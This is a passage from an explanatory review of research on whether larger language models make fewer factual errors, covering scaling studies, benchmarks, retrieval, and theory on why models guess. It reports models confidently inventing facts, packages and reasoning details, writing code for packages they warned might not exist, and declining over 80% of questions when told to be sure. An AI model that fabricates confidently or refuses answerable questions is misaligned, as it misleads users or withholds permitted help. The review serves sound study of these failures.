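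In the middle of the range, the relationship is close to a straight line. Smith and colleagues found that tenfold parameters added about 0.22 to quality in Meta's Llama family, and that tenfold topic frequency added about 0.08 across all four families. By these figures, a topic 100 times rarer lowers quality by 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. Making up for that takes 0.16 / 0.22, or about 0.7, of a tenfold increase in parameters, which is a factor of roughly five. The sigmoid, fitted to all 16 models at once, gives a factor of about four. This table gives the quality it predicts:

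| Parameters | 1 million works on the topic | 10,000 works | 100 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10 billion | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 100 billion | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 400 billion | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

A model with 400 billion parameters does about as well on a topic with 10,000 works as a model with 100 billion does on a topic with a million. PLATO-XL has about four times as many parameters as the version of Blender that Bao and colleagues tested. If both had been trained like the models in this study, the formula would give PLATO-XL an advantage of about 0.15 on a topic with a million works and 0.08 on one with 10,000.

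The formula leaves out training, which makes a large difference. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 of the same size averaged 0.05 with its reasoning mode off. Even two Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61 and 0.45. These gaps are as large as the effect of having several times more parameters, so size is a poor guide when comparing just two models from different laboratories, such as PLATO-XL and Blender.

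The references also show how recall fails. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 cited works by a first author named Smith on all 24 topics. Larger models made up fewer references and recalled papers that were less famous. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

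Very rare topics remain difficult at any size available today. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far beyond the size range of the models they fitted.

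### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the formula with superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. The concepts then have to share dimensions, and their vectors overlap. When the model retrieves one concept, it also picks up a little of the others:

retrieved signal = the concept's own signal + overlap with all the other concepts

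In N dimensions, two random vectors typically overlap by about 1/√N. This overlap acts as noise during recall, so a model with four times as many dimensions has about half the noise. Training on a fact more often strengthens its signal. The model recalls the fact if the signal rises above the noise, so more parameters can make up for fewer mentions, and vice versa. Rare facts have the weakest signals, so a smaller model, which has more noise, loses them first.

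To derive the formula from this picture, the researchers assume three power laws: signal strength depends on a fact's frequency, the number of usable dimensions depends on the number of parameters, and a fact's frequency depends on the number of works on its topic. Their data show only the combined effect, so they cannot test the three separately. They chose the sigmoid because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, and acknowledge that the theory does not require it. Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. For instance, the training objective alone favours common facts.

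Fine-tuning experiments by Kaplan and colleagues offer some independent support for interference between facts. After they taught a model that Bergadena, an invented place with a city-like name, is in Greece, it started giving wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Lack of space would have caused forgetting in both cases, so overlap between similar names is the better explanation. But the experiments added facts after pre-training and did not test how noise changes with model size.

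The number of works on a topic is also an imperfect measure of how often the topic appears in the training text, which the researchers could not inspect. A larger number of works also makes the task easier, because a model asked for ten papers on climate change can pick the ones it remembers best from more than a million, whereas on rural school dropout it has only 32 to choose from. This difference may explain some of the apparent effect of frequency. A cleaner test would vary how often a model sees particular facts during training, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their biographies.

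### From better recall to fewer false statements

These experiments make it likely that a larger model recalls more facts than a smaller one if both learn from similar material. The PLATO-XL paper claims that its model makes fewer false statements, which does not necessarily follow from recalling more facts. Smith and colleagues asked models for ten references without commentary, so a model that could not recall ten was likely to invent some. Roberts and colleagues trained T5 to answer every question. In tests that require an answer, each additional fact a model recalls replaces an error.

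In conversation, a model that stores more facts may also state more of them, as PLATO-K did, and so make more errors per reply. It may also take on more obscure subjects, where it lacks the facts. Roberts and colleagues noted that even their best models produced "realistic-looking answers" when unsure. Recall scores treat a wrong answer the same as declining to answer, so they don't measure how often this happens. When models in Li's test did not answer an obscure question correctly, they gave a wrong answer instead of declining between about 3% and 99% of the time, depending on the model.

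## Do larger dialogue models make fewer factual errors?

Showing whether size reduces errors in conversation requires counting them, and few researchers have done this for several sizes of one model. Mi and colleagues found almost no difference between their two PanGu-Bot models, but the larger had only 2.6 billion parameters. The widest comparison uses Google's LaMDA models, which have 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters.

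### LaMDA at three sizes

Thoppilan and colleagues took 784 turns from the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations and had each model write the next reply. Three crowdworkers judged whether each reply made a factual claim and, if so, whether a known source supported it. The majority decided. The paper reports two scores:

groundedness = replies with supported claims / replies with claims

informativeness = replies with supported claims / all replies

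A reply such as "That's a great idea" lowers informativeness but has no effect on groundedness. Neither score gives an exact hallucination rate, because an unsourced claim may be true and a source may be wrong.

Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that make a claim. Subtracting informativeness from this leaves the share of all replies with an unsupported claim. For the smallest model, this is

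29.2% / 0.45 − 29.2% = 64.9% − 29.2% = 35.7%

The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Model | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with a claim | Replies with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, pre-trained only | 45.0% | 29.2% | 65% | 36% |
| 8 billion, pre-trained only | 47.1% | 29.5% | 63% | 33% |
| 137 billion, pre-trained only | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71% | 30% |
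| 137 billion, fine-tuned for quality and safety | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74% | 24% |
| 2 billion, fine-tuned, with search | 53.0% | 41.8% | 79% | 37% |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned, with search | 64.6% | 50.2% | 78% | 28% |
| 137 billion, fine-tuned, with search | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85% | 23% |

Among the models without fine-tuning, the largest has nearly 70 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its groundedness is 13 points higher, a gap too large to be chance. The improvement is smaller when counted over all replies, because the largest model made claims more often. Of its replies, 30% contained an unsupported claim, compared with 36% for the smallest model. If replies are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 60.

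The largest model also trained for much longer, taking 3 million steps compared with 501,000 for the smallest and 521,000 for the middle one. All three used the same number of tokens per step, so the largest processed about 770 billion tokens and the others about 130 billion each. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, training the largest model took roughly 400 times as much computation as training the smallest. The smaller models each processed less than 5% of the available text and the largest about 27%, so the largest model's training text probably repeated many facts more often and included some that were missing from the others'.

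The two smaller models trained for almost the same number of steps, so comparing them is a fairer test of parameter count. Quadrupling the parameters raised groundedness by only 2.1 points, and a difference that small would arise by chance about half the time. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at memorising uncommon knowledge, which is plausible, but their results cannot separate this from the effect of longer training.

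LaMDA also had better data for learning facts than PLATO-XL. Half of LaMDA's pre-training data was dialogue and an eighth was English Wikipedia, the source of the test's topics. A model trained only on social media might gain less from the same increase in size.

### What fine-tuning and search added to LaMDA

The first round of fine-tuning was not aimed at facts. Crowdworkers labelled replies as sensible, specific, interesting or unsafe, and the model learned to predict these labels. It then used its predictions to discard unsafe candidate replies and rank the rest by

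3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The researchers also used the predictions to select 800,000 good turns from the pre-training dialogues, and trained the model on them again. Groundedness rose from 57.9% to 67.9%, almost as much as it rose between 2 and 137 billion parameters. New knowledge probably doesn't explain the gain, because the model had already been trained on these dialogues. Perhaps replies that make sense in context are also more likely to be accurate.

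In the second round, the researchers trained LaMDA to check its own drafts, using 40,000 dialogue turns in which crowdworkers had looked up claims and rewritten replies. When a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Miró, although her first solo exhibitions came after his career. LaMDA searched for the two names, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with a fact from the search results, that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture.

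Search raised the largest model's groundedness by another 5 points, to 73.2%. But the share of all replies with an unsupported claim fell only from 24% to 23%, because the model now made claims more often, in 85% of its replies. In the smallest model, the two rounds together raised groundedness by 8 points but slightly increased the share of replies with an unsupported claim.

Size mattered more once the models could search. The 8-billion-parameter version was 12 points ahead of the 2-billion one, although their pre-training was almost equally long. It also made clearly fewer unsupported claims across all replies. Larger models may be better at choosing what to look up and at rewriting a draft to fit what they find. The 8-billion version with search also beat the 137-billion model without fine-tuning.

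Search did not always prevent mistakes. A user asked LaMDA when the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon, and it correctly answered that he had not. Three questions later, it said that he had brought back rock samples from the moon.

### Looking things up before replying

Shuster and colleagues had models consult Wikipedia before writing anything. Their retriever, a separate network, turns the conversation into a vector and finds the passages whose vectors match it best, out of about 21 million. The main model then reads these passages along with the conversation. In one design, called RAG-Sequence, the probability of a reply is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

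p(reply | conversation) = Σ p(passage | conversation) × p(reply | conversation, passage)

All nine models in the human evaluation started from BART-Large, a general language model with 400 million parameters. The model without lookup hallucinated in 68% of its replies, and those with lookup did so in 8% to 22%. The share of replies containing some correct information rose from 34% without lookup to between 81% and 98% with it, so lookup did not reduce errors by making the models avoid facts. In a chat about Elvis Presley, the model without lookup said its favourite of his songs was "Love Me Do" and dated it to 1999, although it is a Beatles song from 1962. A model with lookup chose "Heartbreak Hotel" and gave the correct year, 1956.

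The effect is large, but the test favoured lookup. The conversations covered topics that were absent from the fine-tuning data, so a model without lookup had the least to draw on. The annotators, who worked in the same lab, also saw the passage behind each reply, so they could presumably tell which model worked without lookup. They rated only about 100 replies per model, too few to determine which form of lookup works best.

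The 68% rate is not comparable with PLATO-XL's 2.4% in English self-chat. Almost every BART reply contained either correct information or an error, whereas chit-chat can go on for many turns without a checkable fact.

Shuster and colleagues also varied the size of the model that reads the passages. They scored the replies with Knowledge F1, the word-overlap measure described earlier.

| Model with lookup | Parameters | Knowledge F1, familiar topics | Knowledge F1, new topics |
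|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | 90 million | 23.9% | 21.3% |
| Blender | 400 million | 23.2% | 20.5% |
| Blender | 3 billion | 20.2% | 18.7% |
| T5 | 220 million | 25.5% | 22.4% |
| T5 | 770 million | 25.2% | 22.9% |

The scores fell as Blender grew and hardly changed for T5. The researchers suggest that the largest Blender relied on its conversational fluency instead of the passages. But a lower score does not necessarily mean more errors, because a model may state other true facts. Every model in the table could also look things up, so the scores are a poor measure of what larger models have memorized.

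The paper's conclusion that hallucination occurs "independently of language model size" goes further than its evidence. Human raters assessed hallucination in only one size of model, and the comparison across sizes did not count errors. LaMDA's results suggest that, among models with search, larger ones hallucinate less. However, its developers trained it specifically to check claims, and larger models may learn that skill better.

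### What the training text contains

The benefit of extra parameters also depends on the training text. As noted earlier, a version of Gu and colleagues' Chinese model EVA2.0 that started from a document-trained model answered 25 of 50 factual questions correctly, compared with 8 for a version that learned from dialogue alone. Even with so few questions, that difference is very unlikely to be chance. The document-trained version had received more training in total, though, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

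The document-trained version was somewhat worse at chatting. Annotators judged 62% of its replies specific to the conversation and 74% sensible, compared with 70% and 76% for the dialogue-only version. These differences are small for so few samples. Its replies also overlapped less with what people had written in 10,000 multi-turn social media conversations (a BLEU-4 score of 1.84 against 2.89). This partly reflects style, since a model trained on books and articles may sound less like a social media user. Gu and colleagues wanted a chit-chat bot, so they chose the dialogue-only version. The finished model got the name of the world's highest mountain wrong, and they blame such errors on "knowledge-sparse" social media data.

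For a model trained only on social media, such as PLATO-XL, more parameters would probably help less than better training text, which Baidu later used for PLATO-K. But the EVA2.0 experiment tested answers to direct questions, not false statements in ordinary chat.

The English evidence is less clear. In Shuster and colleagues' tests without lookup, their 400-million-parameter version of Blender, trained on Reddit, scored 16.3% on Knowledge F1. BART-Large, trained on Wikipedia and books, scored 17.4%, and the 770-million-parameter T5, trained on web pages, scored 14.6%. Training on documents gave no consistent advantage over training on Reddit. However, all three models had been fine-tuned on conversations about Wikipedia topics, which may have narrowed the differences between them, and Knowledge F1 is a crude measure of accuracy.

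### Sizes of current assistants

Developers train general assistants on far more than social media, but these models still make many errors on hard questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of early 2026 in three-turn conversations. Each conversation opened with a question about law, research papers, medical guidelines or programming, and a language model playing the user then asked two follow-up questions. The assistant had to cite a source for its factual claims.

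For law, research and medicine, a program sampled up to five claims from each answer, searched the web and read the cited sources in full. It marked a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support the claim. A true statement with the wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination, so the rates are higher than the share of false statements. For programming, an answer failed if it used a package, function or option that does not exist. The programming rates are therefore per answer, while the rates for the other three subjects are per claim.

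| Model, without search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64% | 93% | 93% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 93% | 96% | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 87% | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 89% | 89% | 48% | 70% |
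| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% | 62% |

In all three families, the average hallucination rate falls from the smallest version to the largest. This is the best recent evidence that larger models hallucinate less in conversation. Its main weakness is that the developers have not published parameter counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much larger each version is or whether its training differed in other ways.

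Most of the improvement came in law and programming. In research and medicine, even the best versions failed on about 84% to 86% of claims, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5 mini in medicine. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. This fits the earlier finding that models lose rare facts first. Fan and colleagues suggest that titles and function names appear in many places online, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. A model can then name a real paper but misreport its contents.

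On more than 120 claims from the research questions, the automatic judge agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether a source was real, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Mistakes at that rate could obscure small differences between models, but probably not the 20-point gap between Haiku and Opus.

Other changes had effects as large as those of size. GPT-5.2, a later version of GPT-5, had an average rate of 58.8%, 13 points lower than GPT-5. That equals the gap between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5. Letting GPT-5 reason before answering reduced its rate by 7 points, but DeepSeek's model showed no benefit from reasoning. More reasoning did not reliably help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. It also made more claims as effort increased, which gave it more opportunities for error.

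Errors tended to increase over the conversation in subjects that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later, probably because its earlier answers remained in the context. In programming, errors tended to decrease, perhaps because users' follow-up questions narrowed the task. Tests with a single question would miss both effects.

### How much search helps now

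Web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, a larger drop than the gap between Haiku and Opus. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. Fan and colleagues tested search only with these two models, so their results do not show whether a small model with search would match a larger one.

On research questions, search mostly solved the problem of wrong or invented references but not that of misreported content.

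| Model, research questions | Wrong references | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT cited more research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDF files that the models could not open from the links they found. This difference in sources may explain why Claude's citations supported its claims better. Search slightly raised the hallucination rate in two cases, from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus in programming and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 in law.

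Search may also narrow the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results from FACTS, a Google test with separate questions for memory and search. From memory, Gemini 3 Pro was right 76.4% of the time, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. On the search questions, the scores were 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%. Part of this narrowing may be due to differences between the two sets of questions.

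Recall from memory can be a poor predictor of hallucination. Opus gave far fewer correct answers from memory than Gemini 3 Pro, but had a slightly lower hallucination rate in Fan and colleagues' conversations without search (60.0% against 61.9%).

### Error rates in everyday use

Most conversations are easier than these tests. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models on real ChatGPT use with web browsing switched on. OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. If every claim is either correct or wrong, the published figures also give the number of wrong claims per reply:

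wrong claims per reply = correct claims per reply × share wrong / (1 − share wrong)

| Model | Share of claims wrong | Replies with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per reply | Wrong claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

The model gpt-5-thinking made nearly as many correct claims as o3 and about 70% fewer wrong ones, so it was more accurate without saying much less. The improvement from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main is partly due to replies that were shorter or contained fewer factual claims, since correct claims also fell by 13%. These comparisons are between generations of models whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed, so they cannot show whether extra parameters contributed.

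Later figures show that newer models are not always more accurate. According to the news site AIgazine, the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5.2 puts the share of wrong claims on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations at 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Across the same three models, the share of replies with a major error went from 7.3% to 8.8% to 5.8%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had an error rate of 53.8% in Fan and colleagues' test without search, where the questions were much harder and each claim also needed a source that supported it.

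## Why do larger models still state falsehoods?

A model's error rate depends on how much it knows and on what it does when it does not know. On a test where every question has one short answer, the two combine in a product:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = share not answered correctly × share of those answered wrongly

Larger models recall more facts, but they are not necessarily better at declining questions they would get wrong, so they can still state more falsehoods than smaller models. For example, a model that answers 40% of questions correctly and never declines gets 60% wrong, while one that answers only 20% correctly but declines three-quarters of the rest gets 20% wrong.

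### Why pre-training leads to false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pre-training would produce false statements even if the training text contained none. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compare generating statements with the apparently easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid. Their proof turns a language model into a sorter:

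1. Half of the test statements are valid ones of the kind found in the training text. The other half are plausible errors picked at random.
2. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
3. The sorting error is the share of test statements that end up in the wrong group.

The share of errors in what the model generates then has a lower limit:

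generated errors ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses and |E| is the number of wrong ones. If the question is someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its average loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. If a well-calibrated model would sort 10% of birthday statements wrongly, at least 19% of the birthday statements it generates must be wrong.

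Birthdays are hard to sort because they follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell from examples of other words, but no other person's birthday helps it work out yours. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a limit from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that are the only mention of a fact. With N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

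generated errors ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, the third term alone subtracts 12 points, so the limit is much weaker.

The number of facts that appear only once in a text can be used to estimate how many never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a large text are of people mentioned only once, about a fifth of the mentions in further text will be of people the first text never mentioned. A calibrated model states birthdays about as often as the text does, including for people who were not in its training data, and almost all of those people's dates are wrong.

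This formula does not include the number of parameters. Kalai and colleagues also show that an ideal learner could reduce its error rate to about the singleton rate, but it would have to remember facts after a single mention. Allen-Zhu and Li found, using invented biographies, that real models need far more repetition. Extra parameters can therefore bring a model's error rate closer to the singleton rate but not below it. More text can lower the singleton rate if it repeats facts that had appeared only once.

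Other errors occur because a model is badly suited to a task, and a better method can fix them where a large number of parameters has not. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three. It receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and found the single D.

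False statements are still avoidable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It is also badly calibrated as a model of human text, because people write "I don't know" much less often. To reduce errors, a developer has to move the model away from imitating its pre-training text, which further training can do.

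### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but its rubric may still rank such a reply below one that contains hallucinations.

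A developer who grades answers only as right or wrong, then picks the version of a model with the higher score, can end up picking the one that hallucinates more. Suppose two versions can reliably answer the same 40 questions out of 100. The first declines to answer the remaining 60, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. The second scores higher, 46 to 40, even though it gave 54 wrong answers and the first gave none.

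The remedy they propose is to announce a confidence threshold t with each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering and none from declining. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% a mistake costs 1 point, at 75% it costs 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and at 90% it costs 9. With a 1-point deduction, the guesser in the example falls to −8 and the cautious model stays at 40. Each guess had only a 10% chance of being right, so guessing would pay only at a threshold below 10%.

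Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. Someone writing a pub quiz may welcome a guess that a pharmacist would not. If the instructions give the threshold, a single model can be the best at every level. Otherwise, a cautious model will do best under some penalties and a bolder one under others.

One objection to this account is that the mathematics applies to facts that are random and independent, while many real facts come with clues, such as a surname that suggests a nationality. Another is that it covers only some of what people mean by truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory, a fact is any statement that the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. By that definition, a chatbot that repeats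 a popular myth from Reddit has not hallucinated. The 2025 paper avoids the problem by assuming that all the training text is valid, and notes that the mistakes in real text should lead to more errors.

The argument about grading is harder to test. Kalai and colleagues support it with reasoning and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not train models under different scoring rules. Sorting replies into three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") also leaves out many good replies, such as giving a range of dates or asking what the user meant. And a model can be too cautious. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025), GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions when told to answer only when sure.

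### Do knowledge and guessing change together with size?

Answering this requires a test that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built one for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and programming. Models work from memory, with instructions to answer only if they are confident. The test's hallucination rate is the second factor in the product at the start of this section:

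hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

A net score adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and scales the result to between −100 and 100. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above zero, so a program that declined every question, and so scored zero, would have ranked fourth.

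The last two columns of the table follow from the published accuracy and hallucination rates for November 2025.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

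Claude 4.5 Haiku gave far fewer correct answers than the other models but also the fewest wrong ones, because it declined to answer so often. When it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-5. Haiku did worse than the larger Claude models in Fan and colleagues' conversations, which required detailed claims with citations. Whether a small model hallucinates less than a large one can therefore depend on how easy the test makes it to decline.

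These rates are much higher than a user would normally see, because Jackson and colleagues wrote questions for experts and tried them on leading models to make sure they were difficult.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that, among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to answer more questions correctly but were not always more reliable. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was 51%, one of the lowest at the time.

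Later results show that a model can answer many more questions correctly and still guess at most of the rest. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest net score in late 2025, at 13 points, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put its accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. These figures imply that about 53% of its responses were correct and 40% were wrong, so it gave wrong answers to roughly 85% of the questions it did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5, which led on accuracy earlier in 2026, answered 57% correctly and had a net score of 20, according to Artificial Analysis. It therefore answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 86%.

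Two very different models rank near the top of *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, with 68% of questions correct. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. It answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but made less than a quarter as many mistakes. For this edition, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

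Right-or-wrong grading may encourage guessing, but it evidently does not prevent a developer from training a model to decline. Developers all compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates in November 2025 ranged from 26% to over 80%.

### Requests that have no right answer

Programming is a clean test of whether a model declines when it should. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. Some contradicted a theorem, such as one for code to count the different items in a data stream exactly in fixed memory. Others named a software package or feature that did not exist. The researchers tested 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters and counted a response as a hallucination if its code relied on something that does not exist or cannot work. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human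 labels 94% of the time.

| Model size | Theoretically impossible requests | Nonexistent packages and features | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 77% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 51% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 40% |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibility, which textbooks discuss at length. They improved less on invented names, because nobody writes that a package called "dotenv-vault-lite" was never published. A model has to infer that the package doesn't exist from having no memory of it. Sixteen of the 17 models wrote instructions for using it, and the largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, also included a security tip. Invented packages are a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to make up.

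Models caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time but hallucinated on 94% of requests for invented JavaScript packages with ordinary-looking names. They also hallucinated more often when the request was for internal documentation (64%) than when the user claimed to be learning the language (43%). A model's knowledge is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how readily it complies.

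In about a fifth of the hallucinations, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway, so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain these errors. The models were not overcautious in general, since they wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled.

However, the four smallest models all date from 2023 or 2024 and the five largest from 2025 or 2026, so better training could explain part of the improvement between the size groups. Dasu and colleagues consider two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 21 and 117 billion parameters, the best comparison because the two models share a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but about as often on invented names (80% against 79%).

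The two versions in this pair are close in size by one measure, which makes the comparison less decisive. Each uses only some of its parameters for each token, 3.6 billion in the smaller and 5.1 billion in the larger. Another pair in the same study had the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Coder, released in both sizes in 2024, hallucinated on 69% of requests with 7 billion parameters and on 37% with 32 billion. Greater size can clearly reduce hallucination within a family, but it does not reliably do so.

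### Does longer reasoning help?

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users or developers can make it longer. Zhao and colleagues varied its length in 14 models on three sets of factual questions, without giving the models access to outside sources. Longer reasoning did not make most models consistently more accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. The Gemini 2.5 models improved at first, by more than 6 points on one test, because at the lowest settings they often reached the length limit before finishing their reasoning.

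Wrong answers often increased with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, one of the three sets, their share of all questions rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the smaller gpt-oss. For gpt-oss, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined when it reasoned less. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with longer reasoning, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, it had declined to answer instead of finding the right answer. In both cases, longer reasoning mainly changed whether the models answered.

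The reasoning text suggests how a model can turn a guess into a confident wrong answer. Asked about a scientist's award, gpt-oss began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details such as a list it could not have consulted, and ended by expressing fair confidence in the wrong year. When it answered SimpleQA questions incorrectly, the wrong answer also appeared earlier in its reasoning at higher effort, first coming up 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% at high effort.

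Zhao and colleagues correctly argue that extra reasoning cannot add information about an arbitrary fact, because the model's parameters are the only source. But a model may hold information that it fails to produce straight away, and according to Kaplan and colleagues, research published in 2026 found that reasoning can sometimes draw out such facts. Zhao and colleagues also found that some reasoning can be better than none. So some reasoning can help, but the evidence is against expecting steady gains from ever longer reasoning. Fan and colleagues' mixed results with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek in longer conversations fit this reading.

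Reasoning models can also fail to answer at all. In the programming study, MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate, 23%, but on 28 of 361 requests it used all 16,384 of its allowed tokens on reasoning. With a limit eight times as high, it still did not finish five of them.

### Losing facts the model already knew

A model can also make mistakes about facts it had learned, and fine-tuning is one cause. In the experiment described earlier, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on equal numbers of known and new facts. Before doing so, they set aside other questions that the model answered correctly every time. Within one or two epochs (passes through the training examples), the model had learned the question format and got 93% of these questions right. Its score then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, the score stayed at about 96%.

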